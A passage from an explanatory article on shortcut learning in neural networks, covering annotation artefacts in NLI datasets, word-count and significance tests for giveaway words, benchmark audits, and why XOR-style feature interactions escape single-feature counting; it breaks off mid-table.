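# Shortcut learning in deep networks: why nonlinear shortcuts are harder to identify than co-occurrence artefacts

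## What a shortcut is and what it means to identify one

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives the right answers for its training examples, and for others like them, without doing the intended task. For example, a program that sorts photographs of animals may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It will score well on photographs of cows in fields but fail when the cow is on a beach. Researchers have found shortcuts in image recognition, language processing, medical imaging and hiring software. Some are easy to find, such as a word that appears mostly in examples with one answer, which counting words will reveal. Others depend on a combination of input properties, none of which predicts the answer alone, so counting single properties will miss them.

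### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. To build one, people collect examples and label each with its category, such as "cow" or "camel". Most of this research is about deep neural networks, which are classifiers made of long formulas arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights that start out random. The network computes an answer for an example, and a loss function measures the error as a single number. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. Training repeats these steps many times, usually on small batches of examples.

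Nothing in the training procedure describes the task itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets pictures and labels, but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. The network can therefore learn any rule that lowers the loss. If most of the waterbirds are swimming, the rule "there is water in the background" lowers it a lot.

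The usual check is to hold back a random subset of the examples and test the trained network on them. This is an in-distribution test, often called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples drawn by a different process, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

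*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including real use. Many possible rules do not fit the training examples. Others overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both sets of examples and fails only out of distribution, where the intended rule would still work.

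In their toy demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted shape, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller than the stars. If all the test pictures share the layout and sizes of the training pictures, no test score can distinguish these rules from the intended rule of classifying by shape.

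The best-known precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people looked for a trick and found none. The public shows had all been in-distribution tests, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. When Hans could see the person asking, he got 50 answers out of 56 right; when he could not, he got 2 out of 35. Pfungst concluded that the horse needed something he could see, but had to watch the questioners to find out what it was. They tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed, without knowing it, when the horse reached it.

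### Single features and combinations

A feature is any property computable from an input, such as the presence of a word, the brightness of a pixel, or the number of rules in a puzzle. The core feature is the one the task is meant to test, such as the shape of the star. An artefact is a regularity introduced by how people collected or sampled the data, as when every waterbird picture has a photographer's signature. An artefact is part of the data, whereas a shortcut is a rule that a trained model follows. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same distinction, using "spurious correlation" for the regularity in the data, and adds that some of these correlations come from the world. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a shortcut can exist without any mistake in the sampling.

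The marginal correlation of a feature is its association with the label when one ignores every other feature. An interaction is information about the label that appears only when one looks at several features together. The stars and moons contain an interaction. If each kind of object appears equally often in its two corners, half the stars and half the moons are on the left, so knowing the side doesn't help predict the label. Knowing whether the object is high or low doesn't help either, but knowing both determines the label. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). A rule built on it is a nonlinear shortcut, because no weighted sum of "left or right" and "high or low" reproduces it.

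But this depends on the list of features one starts from. If we replace the two questions with one, "is there anything white in the top left corner?", the answer alone is a strong sign of a moon. An investigator who thinks of this combined feature will see a marginal correlation where another sees an interaction.

Formal definitions differ in how they treat interactions between features. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the correlation between one input feature and the target at a time, so it misses an interaction unless someone has already listed the combination as a feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose an algorithm for a given problem, splits the whole input into a core part, z_core, and a spurious part, z_spurious, either of which can hold many features. With z_core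 fixed, the right answer y depends on z_spurious in training but is independent of it in deployment. Shortcut learning is then reliance on z_spurious.

This definition covers interactions, but like any definition based only on the data, it misses cases where two rules fit equally well and training happens to produce the wrong one. In the stars and moons data, shape already determines every label, so position adds no information and would not count as spurious, even though the network used it.

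### What "simple" can mean

People often describe shortcuts as simple. That can mean that the rule combines few features, that a network learns it easily, or that a person can see and describe it. These are separate properties, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Faint noise shows most clearly that a shortcut can be easy for a network to learn and hard for people to see. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied methods for making photographs useless as training data by adding to each one a disturbance too weak for people to notice. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, could sort the noise patterns from several of these methods by label with 91.5 to 100% accuracy on the patterns it had been fitted to. The same kind of model reached only 49.9% on the clean pictures. They then made their own noise, also too faint to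 notice, from random clusters of points, with one cluster per label, and added it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On clean test pictures, a network trained on the clean photographs scored 94.7%, while one of the same design trained on the noisy photographs scored 13.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The second network had readily learned a shortcut that was just a weighted sum of single pixels.

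Later work, including *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, still describes such noise as an imperceptible shortcut. But Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that networks trained on data of this kind also learn useful features, and that reweighting those features can restore high test performance. A network can therefore follow a shortcut and still contain much of what it would need to do the task. The paper also reports a case in which the noise worked without being linearly separable.

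The noise in these experiments was deliberate, but ordinary photographs also carry faint traces of how they were processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers, a linear classifier could often tell which of six compression levels a picture had, with over 80% accuracy for some networks. The traces also affected object recognition, which improved when pictures of the same kind of object shared a compression level and got worse when pictures of different kinds of object shared one instead.

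How easily a network learns a rule depends partly on how many features the rule combines. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a small two-layer network favours a linear shortcut over a true XOR rule when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Other properties, such as a feature's size in an image, also matter. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture held a circle and a square, and the colour of either shape alone was a clue to the label. When they made the circle larger, a standard image network relied on its colour more than an ideal classifier would, even where the square's colour was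 the better guide.

A shortcut does not have to be the easiest rule available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested two differently constructed shortcut labels on Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds. Early in training, the network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and the other more slowly. Detection methods that look for whatever a network learns first could miss the slower one.

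### Four meanings of "identify"

Identifying a shortcut can mean showing that some shortcut exists, naming it, showing that a particular model uses it, or judging that its use is illegitimate. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The existence of a shortcut is often the easiest thing to establish, because it only takes a result that the intended rule could not produce. Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, publicised a study in which models appeared to tell from X-rays of people's knees whether they drank beer. Knees don't show this, so the models must have used something else in the images. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts more systematically by blacking out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays and training models on what was left. For pneumonia, the models reached an AUC of at least 0.74. (AUC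 is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A baseline given only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60. Something outside the lungs therefore correlates with the diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't identify it. For other conditions in the study, good performance may not indicate a shortcut, since fluid around the lungs, for instance, may itself be visible outside the masked area.

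Naming a shortcut means saying which feature, or combination of features, carries the information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Once someone has named the token, anyone can cover it and test the model again. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes how hard naming remains when nobody has labelled the suspect attributes in advance. A drop in accuracy shows that a model relies on something, but not what it is. Interactions also make naming harder than any other step, because the name has to cover several features and the relation between them.

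A dataset can contain a cue that a given network doesn't use, so a claim of reliance is about one trained model. Sourget and colleagues' models trained on images without lungs show what can be predicted from the rest of the image. To learn what ordinary models use, they tested networks trained on full X-rays on masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This suggests that they rely on the surroundings, although masked X-rays are unfamiliar inputs and masking may damage useful detail at the edge of the lungs.

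For text, *UNMASK* (2026) begins with a statistical screen. Suppose the word "refund" is more common in negative reviews. The screen takes the training reviews that contain "refund" but are not negative, and checks whether the model labels them negative more often than it does comparable reviews without the word. Only cues that show this effect go on to counterfactual tests, which alter the text to see whether the prediction changes. The screen can miss a shortcut, because a large network may memorise the exceptions in its training data and so label those reviews correctly.

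Whether a feature is legitimate is a judgement about the task, which no measurement of the data or the model can settle. If the aim is to sort birds by habitat, the background is the core feature and the plumage is a distraction. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make this judgement across 287 papers. The objection was that a correlation fails to generalise in 44% of the papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it is harmful in 28% and that a human would not use it in 18%, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the meaning of "spurious" in statistics.

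The appeal to generalisation, the most common of these and seemingly the most objective, still depends on a judgement about which new conditions a rule should survive. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely state that judgement. No rule survives all conditions, so whoever designs an out-of-distribution test has to decide which changes are fair. The form of a rule also doesn't show whether it is a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a model in which the correct rule is an interaction between features and the shortcut is a linear cue.

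## How word counts reveal simple artefacts

Investigators can find single words associated with one label by counting how often each word appears with each label and comparing the counts with those expected by chance. Researchers developed this method mostly on natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

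### Giveaway words in natural language inference

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 550,000 of these pairs. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs, and paid crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock; for neutral, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she was not taking money for them.

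Nobody should be able to label such a pair without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many genres, the same method scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. A model given only part of each input is called a partial-input baseline, and this one is a hypothesis-only baseline.

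In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the check on ten NLI datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. To find out which words were responsible, they calculated the share of each word's occurrences that came with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

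In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

These words reflect how the workers did the job. Flickr captions mostly describe activities, so a worker in a hurry can contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues trace other habits to the instructions, which gave the example of two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment described the dogs as "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis added that they were running "to catch a stick". Workers then wrote many entailments containing "animal" and "outdoors", and many neutral hypotheses that added a purpose.

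A good hypothesis-only score doesn't always come from an artefact. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested has hypotheses about the participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% there, against 65.4% for always guessing the most common label, partly because it had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. This is knowledge about the world, but the dataset still doesn't test whether a model uses the premise.

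The two papers helped start a large literature. *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2022) found 121 papers on such flaws in English language-understanding data and models, almost half of them on NLI.

### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

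PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

If the word and the label are unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the PMI is zero. Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) turns the fraction into p(label | word) / p(label). In SNLI each label covers about a third of the examples, so a word with 90% of its occurrences in contradictions has a PMI with the contradiction label of log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1.0 with natural logarithms.

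But a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, scores even higher, because 100% of its occurrences are in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels before calculating. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then counts as 103 out of 303, or 34%, and drops out of the ranking. A word that occurs 3,000 times, 2,700 of them in contradictions, counts as 2,800 out of 3,300, or 85%, and stays near the top.

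But the number 100 is arbitrary, and the ranking can't show whether a smaller skew, such as 40% instead of the expected 33%, is due to chance.

### A significance test for every word

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced the ranking with a statistical test based on a strong assumption about language. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, p(y | x) is then exactly 0.5 for every feature x. They argue that a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by the word "amazing", because it can appear in a sarcastic review or after "not". All the information about the label would then lie in how the words combine.

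Real datasets break this assumption, and the paper models the reason as rejection sampling. Imagine a worker who draws examples from an unbiased source, where half of those containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. The worker keeps every positive one, but throws away each negative one with probability r and draws again. For every 100 positive examples with the word that reach the dataset, 100 × (1 − r) negative ones do. The share of positives is therefore

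p(y | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0, about 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many biased datasets look as if people worked this way, not that people do.

Collecting more data from the same workers doesn't remove the artefact. If the word occurs n times, the observed share has mean 1/(2 − r) and variance (1 − r) / ((2 − r)²n), which the paper prints with an extra square. As n grows, the variance shrinks but the mean stays the same, so a larger dataset has the same artefact and gives stronger evidence for it.

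The test measures that evidence. Let p₀ be the share expected without bias, and p̂ the share observed over n occurrences. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed share and the expected one. If a dataset has three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. A word that comes with one of those labels in 40% of its occurrences then has a z of about 4.2 if it occurs 900 times and about 6.3 if it occurs 2,000 times.

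Either value would be overwhelming evidence if only one word were tested. But SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, and testing each at the 1% level would produce about 280 false alarms in data with no bias. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the required z to about 5. The word in the example needs about 1,250 occurrences to reach that threshold, so it passes at 2,000 and fails at 900.

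On SNLI, the test flagged many more words than a PMI ranking would. "To" and "for" had the highest z for the neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words correlate only weakly with their labels, but they occur so often that chance can't explain the correlation.

### From the dataset to the model

To see whether models use these words, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). They tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the models do use these words, but the easy examples may also be easier for other reasons.

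Gardner and colleagues tested the words more directly by giving a network trained on SNLI pairs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. They recorded the probability the network gave to each label, then compared the 50 words with the highest z for that label with the 50 with the lowest. On average, the probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for its high-z words than for its low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A different network, trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers admit, so these figures show what a network has learned about each word, not how much the word matters in a full sentence.

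Removing an artefact is harder than finding it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Another approach is to have people change a few words in existing examples and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues show that how well this works depends on how often the edits change the label. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing some word are positive, and the edits leave that word in place. If every edit reverses the label, 60% of the edited reviews with that word are negative, and the artefact is as strong as before. If half the edits reverse the label, the edited reviews with that word are split evenly between positive and negative.

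Two edited datasets fit this prediction. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the label changed in 43% of the median word's edited examples, and almost every word fell within the range expected by chance. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and words leaned towards a label about as strongly after editing as before. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues concede is unrealistic for human edits to language.

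### Benchmarks for language models

Hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers still contain giveaway words. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96% on these hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the training data written by GPT-4, mostly in hypotheses meant to contradict captions about something else.

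Later audits applied the method to the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, causation and moral judgement. They counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each question, added measures such as readability, and trained a logistic regression on these features to predict the answer. Because this model is linear, it can combine many weak cues but can't use an interaction between features unless that interaction is included as a feature. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on two, one on corporate lobbying and one on spatial reasoning.

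The evidence that language models use these cues was weaker. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions that the simple classifier got right, with p-values below 0.1 after correction for multiple tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this inconclusive, since those questions may be easier.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues used a much shorter list of features in a September 2026 successor, *Judging by the Cover*. They audited TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression using six properties of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The worst of the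 13 other benchmarks they audited was HaluEval QA, with an AUC of 0.973. Its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3.

They then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most strengthened the pattern, which left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. To test the effect, they trained classifiers to recognise true statements from language models' internal representations, then tested them on new questions in which the false answers had the style of true ones. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on the full dataset and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Guessing would give 50%, so cleaning weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

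Partial-input baselines also work for benchmarks with images and video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a language model on the text of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge the model already had.

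The most direct evidence about recent models comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026), which tested language models on 368 new NLI items that none of them could have seen in training. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI, with its usual cues, and others without the best-known cues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, eight models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items and 37 to 57% on the cue-free ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept a larger share of their performance on the cue-free items. The models were evidently using the cue words, but they could also do the task without them, since they scored 93 to 98% on intact cue-free items. The exact gap between the two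 kinds of item is uncertain because the cue-free hypotheses were longer and a single volunteer checked most of the items.

### Whether "amazing" is a shortcut

Gardner and colleagues claim that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" is good evidence that a reviewer liked a film, and they accept that a system built to sort reviews should use it. But their claim is about tests of understanding, where a model that relies on "amazing" alone has not shown that it can handle "far from amazing".

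Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations differ in kind. Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza, and one writes "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" are informative, meaning that the presence of either makes a positive label more likely. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative, so the label is invariant only to the first word. Other customers may well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail elsewhere than one that relies on "amazing".

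Eisenstein also shows how rarely the competency assumption can hold. In his toy grammar, a sentence names a food, says "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. The food is uninformative only if reviewers like pizza and sushi equally. The verb and adjective are uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use "wasn't". In that case, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts sentiment on its own, although changing either reverses it, which is the XOR pattern of the stars and moons. Any other proportions produce a correlation, even if nobody was biased. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, so uninformative words are "vanishingly rare". A large enough dataset will therefore have a significant z for nearly every word, and significance alone can't show that a correlation is harmful.

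Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A film director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, and a model that ignored it could not do the task. Schlegel and colleagues give an example of negation without contradiction, in which "No cats are in the room" entails "No cats are under the bed".

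Joshi and colleagues criticise Gardner and colleagues for treating any reliance on a single feature as a fault. They also show that it is hard to test for excessive reliance on a necessary feature, because the test has to change the rest of the sentence. They trained a network on MultiNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. It got 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs right and 56.2% of the pairs from HANS, a test set built to catch reliance on shared words. The HANS pairs also use grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, so the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

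The competency assumption is a reasonable target for someone designing a test of understanding, who can choose to balance the words, but it is too broad as a rule for deciding which correlations a model should ignore. Eisenstein is right that this decision requires knowledge of the task, because two words with the same counts can play different roles in the task.

### When counting works

Counting can reveal only the features on an investigator's list. Text is already divided into words, so an investigator can test a whole vocabulary in one pass. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label, although there were few giveaway words. They read a sample of the hypotheses and found that the ones the model had correctly marked as not entailed were mostly ungrammatical. A person or a language model can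 propose more features, but nobody can count a feature until it has been proposed.

Each feature also has to occur often to be detected. With three equally common labels and a threshold of 5, a word that appears with one label 40% of the time needs about 1,250 occurrences, and one that does so 35% of the time needs about 20,000. Most words in any vocabulary occur less often than that.

Finally, a person has to be able to interpret the result. Someone who sees "sleeping" at the top of a list can work out what the crowd workers were doing and change the instructions. A baseline's score is much less informative. When Proebsting and Poliak trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI, a classifier that used only single words reached 64%, and BERT, a pretrained network that reads the whole sentence, reached 72%. The other eight points come from something in the hypotheses that a table of word counts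 doesn't show. Hypothesis-only models also miss any cue that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis.

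## Why counting misses combinations of features

A rule that depends only on how features combine can determine every label in a dataset and still be undetectable from counts of single features. Counting the combinations is possible in principle, but most occur too rarely to distinguish a real pattern from chance.

### Exclusive or and parity

Let x₁ and x₂ be two features, each present (1) in half the examples and absent (0) in the rest, independently of the other. Let the label y be x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. There are four cases:

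| x₁ | x₂ | y | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

The feature x₁ is present in the last two rows, one with label 1 and the other with label 0, so p(y = 1 | x₁ = 1) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The first two rows give the same probability when x₁ is absent. The PMI between x₁ and either label is therefore zero, and collecting more data won't change that. The same is true of x₂, even though the two features together determine the label.

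This dataset exactly meets the definition of a competency problem, so a test of single features would find nothing wrong with it, even if the pattern were an artefact.

The pattern extends to any number of features. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, define a k-parity as a rule that gives 1 when an odd number of k chosen features are present, and 0 when the number is even. With k = 2 this is XOR. Suppose an investigator has found all the features in a parity except one. If an even number of the known features are present, y equals the missing feature, and if the number is odd, y is its opposite. The missing feature is present half the time, so y is 1 half the time in both cases. Any smaller subset also leaves out at least one feature, and is just as useless. A parity of five features therefore leaves nothing to find in any count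 of single features, pairs, triples or sets of four. (Whether a network can learn such a rule is a separate matter, which depends on gradient descent.)

### The trace that unequal features leave

Real features are rarely present in exactly half the examples. Suppose x₂ is present in only 40% of examples, while x₁ is still present in half. When x₁ is absent, y equals x₂, so y is 1 in 40% of cases. When x₁ is present, y is the opposite of x₂, so y is 1 in 60% of cases. A count will now show that x₁ correlates with the label.

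But an investigator who relied on the count would infer the wrong rule. The count makes x₁ look like a weak sign of the label 1, and a classifier that used x₁ alone would be right 60% of the time, whereas the real rule is always right. The count also shows no link between x₂ and the label, although x₂ matters just as much. The investigator might then try to repair the data by discarding examples until x₁ no longer predicts the label. That would produce the four equal rows of the table above, where the count shows no sign of the rule even though the rule still predicts every label.

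The trace also shrinks quickly as the parity includes more features. For independent features, the absolute gap between p(y = 1 | x₁ = 1) and p(y = 1 | x₁ = 0) is the product of |1 − 2p| over the other features in the parity, where p is how often each one is present. If each of the others is present 40% of the time, the gap is 0.2 for a parity of two features, 0.04 for three and 0.0016 for five. With two equally common labels and the z threshold of about 5 from the test for single words, x₁ would have to occur about 625 times for counting to detect a parity of two, 16,000 times for three and 10 million times for five.

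A search can make better use of a trace by continuing from it. ID3, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, picks the single feature that best separates the labels, splits the data by that feature, then repeats this within each part. In the example, it would split by x₁ first and then by x₂, which determines the label within each part. When every feature is present exactly half the time, ID3 fails on parities because no single feature separates the labels better than any other. Brutzkus and colleagues proved that it succeeds, given enough examples, when every feature's frequency differs from one half by some fixed margin and is not too close to 0 or 1. Their proof covers parities of about log n features out of n and assumes that the features are independent, an assumption that does not hold for words.

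When words are rare, a simple count reveals parity. If x₂ were a word in 1% of the examples, y would be 1 in 99% of the examples containing x₁. In text, a hidden pattern is more likely to be a pair of words that goes with a label only when both are present. Suppose there are 550,000 examples with three equally common labels, and each word occurs in 1% of them. Then x₁ occurs in 5,500 examples, of which about 55 also contain x₂. Even if all 55 have the same label, that label's share among the examples with x₁ rises only from 33.3% to 34.0%. The test for single words can't detect this change, so the investigator has to count the pair itself.

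### What it costs to count pairs and triples

The table below shows what counting requires for a dataset the size of SNLI, with a vocabulary of 28,000 words. The simplifying assumptions are the same as before: words occur independently, each in 1% of the examples, and the three labels are equally common. The last row gives the share of a feature's occurrences that must have the same label for the test to flag that feature.

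| | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates to test | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹² |
| Required z | about 5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Expected occurrences of each | 5,500 | 55 | 0.55 |
| Smallest detectable share | 36.5% | about 75% | none |

The number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the combination, since n words form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A computer can count 390 million pairs, and it can skip the many combinations that never occur. Interpreting the results is harder. Every pair that includes "nobody" will lean towards contradiction because "nobody" does so by itself. The investigator therefore has to compare each pair with what its two words predict separately, or the interesting pairs will be hard to find among the redundant ones.

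The stricter test is the smallest obstacle to finding combinations by counting. Even with trillions of candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold only slightly, because the probability of getting a large z by chance falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Moving from words to pairs multiplies the number of tests by 14,000 but raises the required z only from about 5 to 6.6. To pass the test, a pair needs about 1.75 times as many occurrences as a single word equally skewed towards a label, and a triple needs about 2.5 times as many.

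Sparse data do the most damage, because combinations have far fewer occurrences to begin with. For a pair that occurs 55 times, the smallest detectable share is

1/3 + 6.6 × √(2/9) / √55 ≈ 0.75

The z formula is a little too lenient for such small counts. An exact calculation requires 43 of the 55 occurrences, or 78%, to have the same label, so only a pair very strongly associated with one label will pass. A typical triple doesn't occur at all, and even a triple that always had the same label would have to occur 31 times to pass.

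Collecting more data helps, but slowly. To be detected, a pair that has one label in 40% of its occurrences needs to occur about 2,200 times, compared with 1,250 for a single word. If the pair occurs once per 10,000 examples, the dataset would need 22 million examples, which is 40 times the size of SNLI.

Some combinations are much easier to find than these figures suggest, because real words don't occur independently. "Tennis" and "racket", for example, appear together far more often than chance would predict. An investigator who knows the task can also choose which pairs to count. Gardner and colleagues used such knowledge on a classic problem in grammar, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" it belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" the last phrase belongs to "spaghetti". They counted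 each verb together with its preposition, and many of the pairs they singled out were above or close to the threshold for significance. Not all the strong correlations were artefacts, since grammar almost completely settles where "of" attaches after "have".

### Patterns that only the full input contains

Just as counts of single words miss combinations of words, partial-input baselines miss any pattern that spans both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made two altered versions of SNLI to show how trivial such a pattern can be.

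One version of the dataset has three copies of every example, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. For instance, a copy might have "Entailment" as its premise and "Animals are outdoors" as its hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it can't do better than chance. A model given both sentences can score 100% by copying the premise. A premise-only baseline would expose this shortcut.

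The other version defeats both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

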